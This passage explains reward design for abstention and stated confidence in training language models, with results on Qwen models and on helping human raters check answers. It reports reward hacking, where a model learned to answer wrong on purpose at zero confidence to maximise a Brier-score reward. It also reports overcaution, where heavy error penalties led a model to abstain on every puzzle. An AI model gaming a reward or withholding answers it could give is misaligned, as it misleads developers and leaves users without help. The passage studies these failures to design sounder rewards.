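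Training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With $k = 1$, that rate fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With $k = 10$, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles reached 97% during training before falling to about 10%. With $k = 20$, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

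They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics. In this table, the average scores and some of the percentages are calculated from their figures.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score if an error costs 1 | Average score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
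| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered correct ones by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also about 25 points of correct ones, which is worthwhile only where errors are very harmful. No single penalty suits every use, and a model trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated responded only weakly.

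Abstentions show which questions need more effort. When the researchers repeated the question each time the logic-puzzle model trained with $k = 1$ abstained, its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Like any verifiable reward, this score requires a way to check answers during training. Preference pairs can also reward abstention, as the legal example shows, but they do not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

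### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can give an answer with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward can then teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

A standard measure of calibration, the Brier score, penalizes the squared gap between confidence $c$ and outcome. As a reward, it gives $-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. A model can always get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Qwen 2.5 3B learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets.

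Adding a bonus of 1 for correct answers solves the problem only if the bonus is large enough. If the Brier penalty has weight $w$, a model that is right with probability $p$ and states that probability honestly can expect

$$p - w\,p\,(1-p)$$

A deliberate error with zero confidence still earns 0. An honest attempt always earns more than that on average when $w = 1$, but only if $p$ is above 0.5 when $w = 2$. The Australia model, with $p = 0.2$, would average 0.04 from an honest attempt when $w = 1$ and −0.12 when $w = 2$. With $w = 2$, it would do better to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

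The researchers saw this pattern when the model had to answer questions from several documents, some of which they had removed. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Bonus with $w = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Bonus with $w = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score, no bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% |

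With $w = 2$, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, where an honest attempt was less likely to earn a reward. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level.

To avoid such exploits, a reward must be highest on average when the model states its true confidence, and that average must rise with the model's chance of being right. Tan and colleagues prove that a developer can build such a reward from the abstention score. At threshold $t$, the penalty for an error is $t/(1-t)$, a rule they credit to Kalai and colleagues (2026). A model that states confidence $c$ counts as answering at every threshold below $c$ and abstaining at every threshold above it, and its reward adds up the scores across thresholds. A model that states 0.6, for example, risks the penalties for thresholds up to 0.6 but avoids the larger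 ones above it.

Such rewards improve how the model reports its uncertainty. If the model gave "Sydney" a confidence of 0.2, that would help a reader discount the answer, but the evaluator still needs to know that Sydney is wrong.

### Helping raters check claims

When no program can check an answer, developers can make it easier for people to check it. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could search the web to check claims but could not use language models, and those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree. All the annotators worked under the same rules, so the data do not show how much searching helped. People who are allowed to search also may not do it. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in authoritative answers had been told to look facts up.

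According to the model of the rater's score, if searching raised the share of raters who know Australia's capital from 30% to 80%, the confident "Sydney" would win 32% of its comparisons with the hedged "Canberra" instead of 64%. The simulations of label refinement by Ye and colleagues also suggest that better comparisons help. When the comparisons were always correct, the repaired examples became about as accurate as a model trained on the true answers. Real assistance would only approach this upper limit.

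Language models can help raters too, by writing critiques that point out possible flaws in an answer or by debating each other in front of a judge. But the critic may share the error or argue persuasively for it. In a debate over the Australia pair, the model defending Sydney could point out that Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927. That fact counts against both cities, but it can affect the training data only if the rater is allowed to reject both answers or write a new one.
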